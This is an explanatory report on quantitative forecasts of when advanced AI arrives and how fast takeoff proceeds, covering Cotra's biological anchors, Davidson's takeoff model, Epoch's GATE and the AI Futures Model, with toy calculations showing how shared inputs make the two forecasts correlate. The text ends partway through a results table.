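# Why forecasts of when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then takes off move together

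## Arrival dates, takeoff speeds and the models that forecast both

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when machines will be able to do the mental work that people now do, and how abruptly that change will come. Since 2020 a small group of researchers has built mathematical models that forecast dates from assumptions about computing power, research and investment. Several of these models use the same assumptions to estimate both when AI will reach some milestone and how long it will take to get from one milestone to another. Changing an assumption usually changes both results, and an earlier date often comes with a shorter time between milestones.

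### Two quantities on one timeline

An arrival date is the date AI first reaches a named milestone. A takeoff duration is the calendar time between two named milestones, and a takeoff is fast when that time is short.

The arrival date of full automation and the duration of takeoff can each change without the other, so we can't infer from a fast takeoff that it will happen soon. In an invented timeline, AI becomes able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks in January 2031 and all of them in January 2035, which makes the takeoff four years long. If both milestones came two decades later, in 2051 and 2055, the takeoff would still last four years. If full automation stayed in January 2035 but the 20% milestone moved to January 2034, the takeoff would last only one year.

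An arrival date or takeoff speed means little until the forecaster names the milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions were about what machines could do, but one was framed in terms of tasks and the other in terms of occupations, and the answers were 69 years apart. Takeoff durations also depend on the milestones chosen. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. The researcher Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, because he thinks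 the larger disagreement is about the years before human-level AI. Two people who both forecast a three-year takeoff could therefore be describing periods that don't overlap.

### Effective compute

AI systems acquire their abilities through training, which Holden Karnofsky compares on his blog Cold Takes to trial and error on a massive scale. The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten used with 2020 algorithms. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

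The physical part is a matter of money and prices. A developer gets as many operations as its budget will buy, so for the largest training run of the day:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rate of a quantity is the rate at which its logarithm rises. Writing g for growth rate:

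g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

As a made-up example of the rule, if software efficiency doubles in a year, FLOP per dollar rises by 32% and spending doubles, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.32 × 2, or about 5.3. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the contributions are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.30, which sum to 0.72 a year. The contributions must be in logarithms for the rule to work, because the ordinary yearly increases of 100%, 32% and 100% sum to 232%, while the true increase is 428%.

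With this measure, a forecaster can treat the gap between two levels of AI ability as a distance and growth in effective compute as a speed. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

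Effective compute is a less solid measure than the arithmetic makes it look. It depends on a prior measure of capability, because nobody can call one algorithm twice as efficient as another without saying what both are supposed to achieve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own model relies on effective compute, made this point in August 2026 and added that treating training compute as a single number is getting harder to defend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), the paper on its economic model, that the framework reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the supply and quality of data. Davidson also leaves out data.

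Measuring AI capability on a single dimension is a particular problem when modelling how arrival relates to takeoff, because every advance towards an early milestone then counts as an advance towards the later ones. In practice, a technique could make AI much better at writing code but do little for its scientific judgement.

### The feedback loop

The eight-year sum above assumed a steady speed. The speed is unlikely to stay steady, because developing AI is itself work of a kind that AI can do. The loop goes like this:

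1. A company trains a model with more effective compute than the last one. The new model can do some research tasks that its predecessor could not, such as coding an experiment from a short description.
2. The company runs many copies of the model, which has much the same effect as hiring more research staff.
3. The larger research effort finds better algorithms sooner, so software efficiency rises faster.
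4. The company uses those algorithms to train the next model. The same chips now deliver more effective compute, and the next model can do a larger share of the research.

With the earlier invented figures, if AI assistance makes software research run 1.5 times as fast, software's contribution rises from 0.30 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, and the total rises from 0.72 to 0.87. Overall progress is about a fifth faster, because the loop speeds up only one of the three terms.

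Delays and diminishing returns also weaken it. Work that AI cannot yet do holds up the work that it can. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that even if AI made the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster, algorithmic progress as a whole would speed up only about fivefold, because researchers would still spend time waiting for experiments and debating the results. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Step 4 takes time too, because better algorithms only help once someone trains a model with them. When the AI Futures Project started to simulate the training run explicitly, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its model.

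The models differ in what the loop includes. In Davidson's and Epoch AI's models, AI also speeds up hardware research and enlarges the economy, which frees money for bigger training runs, so AI affects all three terms of the sum. The AI Futures Project limits the loop to software research. In Davidson's best-guess run, automation shortens the takeoff from about 12 years to about five.

The loop also starts well before full automation, which is how it affects arrival dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when AI will take over coding at a leading company, and a programming mistake in its model accidentally provided a measure of this effect. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that their code had overstated how much AI would help research along the way, and that this error alone had moved the model's median date by about nine months.

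### From one run to ten thousand

A single run of such a model gives one arrival date and one takeoff duration. Since nobody knows the right inputs, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They describe their uncertainty about each input as a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a random value from every distribution, run the model and record the results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the website that accompanies Davidson's report, summarises 10,000 draws.

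Each run that reaches both milestones produces an arrival date and a takeoff duration. If early arrivals tend to have short takeoffs, a plot of duration against arrival date slopes upward. The points on this plot represent the modellers' own uncertainty after it has gone through their equations. They are easy to mistake for data, but nobody has observed a population of takeoffs.

### The models

Most of these models descend from the work of Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She set out six hypotheses based on biology. One starts from the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another from the computation evolution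 used to produce brains. Three more assume an artificial neural network that takes roughly as much computation to run as a brain. The median estimates for these three range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending largely on how long the network must act before it can tell whether it has done well. Cotra weighted the six hypotheses and, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report, reserved 10% probability for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then used projections of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending to estimate the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by any given year. The model has no feedback loop and no partial milestone, so it forecasts only arrival, not takeoff speed.

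Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and added inputs that her model lacked. These include the gap between 20% and 100% automation, the growth of investment, the diminishing returns to hardware and software research, and the slowdown caused by tasks that AI cannot perform. The model produces year-by-year paths for software, hardware, spending and economic output, and from these the dates at which AI could "readily" automate any given share of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable, that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does those tasks now. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One isolated success such as automated driving could be enough to reach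 a 5% threshold, and the world might already have been transformed by 50%.

With the same compute requirements, Cotra's framework gave a median date of 2053 for full automation and Davidson's gave 2043. Both forecasts are now outdated because chips and algorithms have improved faster than the modellers expected, but the ten-year gap between them is still instructive. It comes from larger training budgets, AI's help with research, and the option of using a great deal of computing power to run the AI after training.

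GATE is an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025. Its users set the effective compute needed for full automation, the returns to research, the penalty for expanding chip production quickly, and how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest. A hypothetical planner then divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to give households the best stream of consumption over time. The results are paths for investment, automation and economic growth. According to Epoch AI's documentation, automation begins once effective compute passes a threshold, and each further order of magnitude automates the same additional share of tasks until none remain. Epoch AI built GATE to study the economy, but anyone can read an arrival date and a takeoff duration off the automation path.

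The AI 2027 forecasts, published in April 2025 alongside a scenario of the same name, handled arrival and takeoff in separate modules. Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines module forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that matches a leading company's best engineer at any coding task and is much faster and cheaper. One of its two methods extrapolated AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its inputs were the horizon at the time (15 minutes at 80% success), how fast it was doubling, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other method started from the date at which AI would max out a set of research-engineering tests and added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between test problems and real work.

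Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff module began where the timelines module ended. For each step up in ability, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. They estimated that going from a superhuman coder to an AI that could do the best researcher's job would take humans about four years, and AI assistance brought the median down to about four months. The module assumed no growth in training compute and always started from a superhuman coder in March 2027. Because that date was fixed, the module could not show whether takeoff would be faster if the superhuman coder arrived earlier.

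The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and has revised several times since, replaced both modules with a single simulation. Its inputs include projections of the leading company's computing power and staff, estimates of how quickly AI is acquiring research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them), and a figure for the effective compute at which AI takes over coding. The project first derived that figure from time horizons, then in August 2026 added company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers) as alternatives. The model outputs a continuous path of AI ability with four main milestones.

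- Automated Coder (AC) is AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers a practical test: given the choice, the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that can fully automate AI research. A company that had it would gain nothing by swapping it for the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
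- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's authors set the bar at twice the margin by which the best humans outdo the typical professional.

Takeoff in this model usually means the time from AC to TED-AI or from AC to ASI, and the two can differ a good deal. Both forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a government-imposed pause. In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

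METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in its own alternative, the subject of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. METR warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. With so many parameters affecting both the arrival date and the takeoff speed, it is hard to see by inspection why the two forecasts move together.

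Davidson identified one strong link between arrival dates and takeoff speeds. If full automation needs less compute, it tends to come sooner, and the climb from 20% automation to full automation tends to be quicker. Other inputs could link a later arrival with a faster takeoff. If full automation comes late, the world will probably have far more chips by then, and the first AI able to do research would have all that computing power available from the start.

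## How shared inputs make two forecasts correlate

When one calculation produces two results, an error in one of its inputs will often throw off both. This problem is familiar in metrology, the science of measurement, where a single set of readings may yield several quantities. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of a standard guide to uncertainty, describes such quantities as "generally mutually correlated because they depend on common input quantities". Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on how each input affects each result and on how uncertain each input is.

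To show this clearly, the toy model below has only four inputs. It is this report's own arithmetic, and its results are not forecasts.

### A model with four inputs

- L is the distance from today's largest training run to full automation, in orders of magnitude of effective compute.
- G is the automation gap, meaning the last part of that distance, between 20% automation and full automation.
- v is the speed of progress before the gap, in orders of magnitude a year.
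- a is the factor by which partial automation raises the speed inside the gap.

AI developers first cover L − G orders of magnitude at speed v, then G orders of magnitude at the higher speed av. The takeoff duration D and the time T from now until full automation are therefore:

D = G / (av)

T = (L − G) / v + G / (av)

Let L = 8, G = 4, v = 1 and a = 2.5. The gap of four is Davidson's best guess, and 2.5 is roughly how much automation speeds up the crossing in his simulations. The other two are just round numbers. With these inputs, AI reaches 20% automation in four years and full automation 1.6 years after that. The table shows what happens when we change one input at a time.

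| Change | Years until full automation (T) | Takeoff duration in years (D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Speed v rises from 1 to 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Feedback a rises from 2.5 to 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Distance L falls from 8 to 6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Gap G falls from 4 to 2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Higher speed and stronger feedback both bring full automation forward and shorten the takeoff, but in different proportions. Speed matters throughout, so doubling it halves both the time until full automation and the length of the takeoff. Feedback matters only during the takeoff, so doubling it shortens the takeoff by 0.8 years and brings full automation forward by the same amount.

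Cutting the distance to full automation brings the date forward by two years but doesn't change the length of the takeoff, because developers reach the 20% milestone sooner but still have as far to go after it. Narrowing the gap between the 20% milestone and full automation halves the length of the takeoff but delays full automation by 1.2 years, because AI starts helping with the work later.

Three of the four changes produce the same 0.8-year takeoff, but they put full automation between 2.8 and 6.8 years away. So even someone who accepted this model and knew the exact takeoff duration would need to know why it was short before concluding anything about the date.

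Davidson finds that takeoff tends to be faster when full automation needs less compute. This is compatible with the result for L because the link in his model comes from other inputs. A low requirement, for example, limits how wide the gap can be, so the two tend to shrink together. If L falls to 6 and G falls to 2 in the toy model, full automation arrives in 4.8 years, after a takeoff of 0.8 years, so arrival is earlier and takeoff is faster than in the starting case.

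In reality, neither speed would be constant. In Davidson's calculation without AI assistance, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer give the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. AI's help also grows gradually as it learns to do more tasks, so *a* is an average over the whole crossing. The speed before the gap can also change without affecting the speed inside it. For example, a chip shortage that ended before AI reached 20% automation would delay full automation without changing the takeoff duration.

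### Trading arrival against duration

The automation gap is the one input in the table that moves the two outputs in opposite directions. To find the rate of exchange, hold L, v and a fixed and differentiate both equations with respect to G:

dD/dG = 1 / (av)

dT/dG = −1/v + 1/(av) = −(a − 1) / (av)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the change in arrival for each year of change in duration:

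dT/dD = −(a − 1)

With a = 2.5, the rate is −1.5, so a narrower gap delays full automation by 1.5 years for each year it cuts from the takeoff. In the table, the takeoff shortens by 0.8 years and full automation comes 1.2 years later. The rate is the same for changes of any size because both outputs are linear functions of G.

Narrowing the gap by one order of magnitude moves that much work from the period when AI helps to the period when it doesn't. The work takes 0.4 years with AI's help, at 2.5 orders of magnitude a year, and a full year without it. Takeoff therefore becomes 0.4 years shorter, while the total time until takeoff ends becomes 0.6 years longer.

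If AI gave no help, a would equal 1 and the trade-off would vanish, because it would not matter where the gap began. With a = 5, each year cut from the takeoff would add four years of delay. Davidson's much more detailed simulation shows the same kind of trade-off, and he warns that an "aggressive" value for takeoff speed is sometimes a "conservative" one for timelines.

This reasoning assumes that L is fixed. Suppose instead that the compute needed for 20% automation is fixed, and the gap is smaller because full automation is easier than expected. L and G then fall by the same amount, and each year cut from the takeoff makes full automation arrive a year earlier. A smaller gap than expected can therefore mean either that partial automation is harder or that full automation is easier, and these have opposite implications for the date.

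### Four sources of correlation

Across many simulated runs, arrival and duration can become correlated in four ways:

- an input enters both outputs
- the modeller assigns correlations between inputs
- the modeller discards some of the runs
- the two outputs share a milestone

We can use the equations to approximate the correlation that comes from the inputs. We first calculate the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive if the quantities tend to be high together and low together. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

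Near the central values of the inputs, we can treat T and D as straight-line functions. Write Tᵢ for the change in T per unit change in input xᵢ, and Dᵢ for the same thing with D. Then:

Cov(T, D) ≈ Σᵢ TᵢDᵢ Var(xᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ TᵢDⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

OpenBfS's *Extension to several output quantities*, a page of documentation on measurement uncertainty, gives the same formula as a double sum. The Var(xᵢ) terms come from inputs that enter both outputs, and the Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) terms come from correlations between different inputs. The covariance terms are zero if the modeller draws every input independently.

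Statisticians make a similar split when they trace the uncertainty in a single output to its sources. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) describes a method that divides an output's variance into a "structural" contribution and a "correlative" one. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) makes the split with a formula like the one above, using derivatives at the inputs' central values and the covariances between inputs.

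To get a number from the toy model, we need to specify how uncertain each input is. We made up the standard deviations below, and we assume for now that the inputs are independent.

| Input | Change in T per unit | Change in D per unit | Standard deviation | Contribution to covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance L | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gap G | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 | −0.24 |
| Speed v | −5.60 | −1.60 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
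| Feedback a | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The contributions to the covariance sum to 0.22, and the correlation is about 0.15. Speed and feedback raise the correlation, while the gap lowers it. The distance L adds nothing to the covariance, but it weakens the correlation by spreading out the arrival dates for reasons unconnected with takeoff. If the modeller knew L exactly, the correlation would be about 0.28.

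Now suppose the modeller believes that a long distance to full automation usually comes with a wide gap, and assigns a correlation of 0.5 between L and G. The covariance of L and G is then 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Multiplying this by L's effect on arrival (1.00) and G's effect on duration (0.40) adds 0.40 to the covariance of T and D, which raises their correlation from 0.15 to 0.48. The equations and the uncertainty about each input have not changed, but most of the correlation now comes from the modeller's judgement about how L and G are related.

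The formula is only reliable for small changes. If v doubles, a straight-line calculation puts full automation zero years from now, but the right answer is 2.8 years. OIML recommends Monte Carlo simulation when a straight line is a poor approximation, or when the distribution of outputs is far from bell-shaped. Takeoff forecasts tend to be lopsided. In Davidson's main simulation, the median takeoff takes 2.9 years, but one in ten takes 12.5 years or more.

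Simulation can introduce another kind of correlation, because modellers discard runs that contradict what they already know. Suppose a modeller thinks L is either 3 or 8 and G is either 2 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely, and keeps v = 1 and a = 2.5.

| Distance L | Gap G | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

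In the last row, the gap is wider than the remaining distance, which would mean that AI had already passed 20% automation. (The remaining three orders of magnitude take 1.2 years at the faster speed.) A modeller who is sure that AI has not got that far must discard the run. Doing so raises the correlation between arrival and duration from −0.19 across all four runs to +0.29 across the other three, because the discarded run combined an early arrival with a long takeoff. Although the modeller drew L and G independently, a short distance now appears only with a narrow gap. Davidson redraws inputs for much the same reason when a run implies that today's AI can already do too much.

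The two forecasts can also correlate because of how a forecaster defines them. If arrival means full automation, its date is the date of 20% automation plus the takeoff duration, so a longer takeoff means a later arrival even if the duration is independent of when the takeoff starts.

The four sources overlap. In the toy model, feedback affects the arrival date only because that date falls at the end of the takeoff. If we had defined arrival as 20% automation, *a* would have dropped out of the arrival equation and contributed nothing to the covariance. Discarding runs creates a correlation between inputs, which has the same effect as one assigned on purpose, but the modeller may not notice it.

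### The forecaster's uncertainty

Suppose a second forecaster accepts the whole toy model, including its central values, but is certain that v is exactly 1. With independent inputs, speed no longer contributes to the covariance and the gap outweighs the feedback, so the correlation is −0.13 instead of the first forecaster's +0.15. The first forecaster expects an early arrival to go with a fast takeoff and the second expects it to go with a slow one, even though they agree about how AI progress works and about the most likely outcome.

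This kind of correlation reflects a forecaster's uncertainty, so it would change if the forecaster learned more. Good data on the speed of progress could switch the first forecaster's correlation from positive to negative, like the second's.

Much of the uncertainty in the published models is a matter of judgement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project says that only some of its values are based on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Its forecasters also set their own values, so the same equations give each of them a different joint forecast.

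The equations are uncertain too, and sampling the inputs doesn't capture that uncertainty. The AI Futures Model's runs tend to pair early arrival with fast takeoff, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wasn't sure this was right. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because of the computing power built up by then. The toy model leaves out this effect, since its feedback factor stays the same however long AI takes to reach the gap.

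### Filtering runs and changing inputs

Forecasters can use a simulation in two ways to estimate what an early arrival of AI would mean for takeoff. They can keep only the runs in which AI arrives early and look at the takeoffs in those runs, which statisticians call conditioning. Or they can change something in the model that makes AI arrive earlier and run it again, which is called intervening. The two methods can give different answers.

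If the toy model has G = 4 and a = 2.5, and v is 1 or 2 and L is 6 or 8 with all four combinations equally likely, the average takeoff is 1.2 years. Full automation arrives within three years only in the two combinations with v = 2, where takeoff lasts 0.8 years. Someone who learned that full automation was less than three years away should therefore lower their expected takeoff time from 1.2 years to 0.8.

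If researchers in the slow run, where L = 8, discover a trick that makes training a hundred times more efficient but changes nothing else, L drops to 6. Full automation then comes two years sooner, in 3.6 years, but the takeoff still lasts 1.6 years. Bringing the date forward doesn't speed up the takeoff, even though an early date was evidence of a fast one in the filtered runs.

The AI Futures Project selected the simulated runs of its own model in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, and looked at how quickly AI would then improve if its research taste were the only thing getting better. It measured how long AI takes, after fully automating AI research, to double the amount by which it speeds that research up. In 35% of the selected runs, each doubling took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 17% of all runs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*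 attributes the difference partly to inputs that strengthen automation both before and after the coder arrives, and partly to correlations that the forecasters assigned. So a superhuman coder in 2027 would be evidence for a fast takeoff, but hurrying to build one by then would not necessarily make such rapid doublings twice as likely.

Forecasters also condition when they bring their own judgement to a model's results. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the model's 70% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 was too high, and preferred 60%. He reweighted the simulated runs to match his own forecast for the coder, then used the reweighted runs to date top-expert-dominating AI. This gave more weight to runs with a late coder, and therefore to the takeoffs in those runs. That is reasonable as long as his reasons for expecting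 a later coder don't also change the takeoff that would follow one. Halstead had some separate doubts about takeoff, so he adjusted its length directly. He randomly assigned each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, and gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months.

Policy questions are about the effect of an intervention. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. The AI Futures Project put this rule into its model from January 2027 and applied it to every incremental improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of about two months for the Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI. The rule would therefore delay the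 first milestone and also lengthen the time between the two by about 1.5 to 3 months. (This range is approximate because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median difference.) The nearest equivalent to the rule in the toy model is a lower value of a.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a similar test on the project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has committed to trying, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

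A one-off delay has a much smaller effect. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by six weeks while its research continues. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. In the toy model, if a government stopped all progress for a year before AI reached 20% automation, full automation would come exactly a year later than it otherwise would, and the takeoff would still last 1.6 years.

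## The compute required for full automation

The full-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task in the forecaster's chosen class. For Davidson, that class is all cognitive tasks, and he calls AI that can do them artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters hold algorithms fixed at one year's level so that the requirement is a single number. Davidson asks how much computation would have been enough if experts in 2020 had suddenly received it, along with two to five years to experiment and design a training run. Later improvements in algorithms count as progress towards that fixed total.

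Estimating the compute required for full automation assumes that some amount would have been enough. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its review of Davidson's report, contrasts the report with the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think someone could find an approach that works much better than deep learning. If someone did, estimates of how far the current approach must scale would tell us little about when advanced AI arrives or how fast it takes off.

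### Cotra's anchors

Nobody has trained an AGI, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Her three neural-network estimates multiply three numbers:

training compute = F × H × N

- F is the number of operations the AI performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra put it at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain.
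- H is the horizon length, meaning how many subjective seconds pass before a training example shows whether the AI has done well.
- N is the number of examples. It rises with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), roughly as their 0.8th power. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Horizon length (H) was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project might not get it for months. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and each tenfold increase in H means training takes ten times as much compute. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with boundaries at about 17 minutes and 12 days.

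Besides the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra used a genome anchor, which assumes an AI with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over long horizons. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary, and the probabilities are hers.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
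| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, Cotra trimmed their lower ends. Training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million. If that were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

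Adding up the probabilities from the top of the table gives 35% after the genome anchor and 65% after the medium-horizon network, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range. Astral Codex Ten puts the median at 10^35. Davidson added one order of magnitude because automating every cognitive task is a higher bar than matching the impact of the Industrial Revolution. He also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. These changes gave him a median of about 10^36.

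Biology constrains this number less than the name "anchors" suggests. Two people who agree about the brain can still differ by a factor of a million or more if one of them thinks short-horizon training is enough. Someone confident in short horizons will estimate a number near 10^31 or 10^32.

### Why easier AGI could mean faster takeoff

Davidson expects a faster takeoff if AGI is easier to develop, because the gap between 20% and full automation must be smaller and developers can cross it at a higher average speed.

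If today's AI can't do 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for full automation can't be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to full automation. When Davidson wrote, the largest run had used about 3 × 10^24 operations. He judged that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27, would not reach 20% automation. If full automation takes 10^36, the gap must therefore be less than nine orders of magnitude, which rules out nothing in the range of one to eight that he thought plausible. If full automation takes 10^31, the gap must be less than four orders of magnitude, his best guess for its size, which rules out many slow takeoffs.

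The arithmetic is hard to fault, but people can disagree about which estimate to revise. Davidson, in his best case for a slow takeoff, suggests using the gap to set a minimum for the compute requirement. Someone with good evidence for a gap of five orders of magnitude should then conclude that 10^31 is too low, and expect a later arrival instead of a faster takeoff.

Davidson's simulation instead keeps the requirement fixed and redraws the other inputs whenever a set of inputs implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development (R&D). He doesn't redraw the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted it for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close. The redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also assumes a moderate correlation between the requirement and the gap, because long-horizon training might be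 essential for full automation but unnecessary for the first 20%.

*GATE* has no such link built into its automation formula. If T is the requirement, Δ the gap in orders of magnitude and f₀ the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, then the share it can do with effective compute C inside the gap is:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ

The logarithms are to base ten. With a gap of four, lowering T from 10^36 to 10^31 moves the start of automation from 10^32 to 10^27 but leaves the gap at four. A user who wants easier automation to come with a narrower gap has to change both settings.

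### Room to use more of the world's chips

Davidson's argument about speed depends on how developers get bigger training runs. Spending on the largest run equals the world's spending on AI computing multiplied by the share that goes to that run. He expected the world's spending to double only about every three years, because companies have to build chip factories. The share can rise much faster, because the chips already exist and a developer only has to buy or reassign them. Davidson assumes that once investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, the share triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.

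If AGI is easy, AI reaches 20% automation early, when the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap to full automation just by raising that share. If AGI is hard, they will have used up this option before takeoff starts.

For a rough calculation, suppose everything other than the share adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is about Davidson's figure without AI assistance.

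| Possible rise in the share during takeoff | Years to cross a gap of 4 | Years to cross a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Tenfold | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Hundredfold | 5 | 2.3 |

With a tenfold rise, the share supplies one order of magnitude and other growth has to supply the rest. That leaves three orders of magnitude for the wide gap but only one for the narrow gap, so halving the gap cuts the takeoff by two thirds. (In the bottom right cell, developers finish crossing before the share reaches its ceiling.)

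The Full Takeoff Model gives some evidence that the speed of crossing the gap matters separately from the gap's size. Davidson varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute required for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff speed, ahead of the gap. Since the gap didn't change when he varied the requirement, the effect must have come from something else, such as faster growth in the largest training run.

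By 2026, however, developers had probably used up some of the room. In 2023 Davidson thought the share could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected the remaining room to fall to one or two by 2030. Linear interpolation between his figures gives two to three in 2026. Even on his schedule, the advantage of an early takeoff has shrunk. A takeoff starting in 2023 would have had about two more orders of magnitude of room than one starting in 2030, while one starting in 2026 would have about one more.

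The true figure could be lower, because the investment boom came sooner than he expected. In his model, investors start spending heavily when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, which he thought would happen around 2034. Astral Codex Ten's review already called that date far too conservative. A boom that starts well before 20% automation raises the share before takeoff, so AI reaches 20% sooner but has less room to accelerate afterwards.

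The size of training runs in 2026 can't settle the matter alone, since a run can grow either when the world has more chips or when the developer uses a larger share of them. In Davidson's model, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's AI computing a few years after investors wake up to AI's potential. If a developer were already near that level when AI reached 20% automation, this reason for a faster takeoff would mostly disappear. The cap on the gap would remain, and a gap half as wide would still take half as long to cross, as the top row of the table shows.

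### Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 10^31

Davidson tested the whole argument by having his simulation rerun with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. According to Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, the distribution for the requirement was the only input assumption that changed. The table gives the results for tasks in the general economy.

| Percentile | Year of full automation, median requirement 10^36 | Year of full automation, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff in years, 10^36 | Takeoff in years, 10^31 |
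|---|---|---|---|---|
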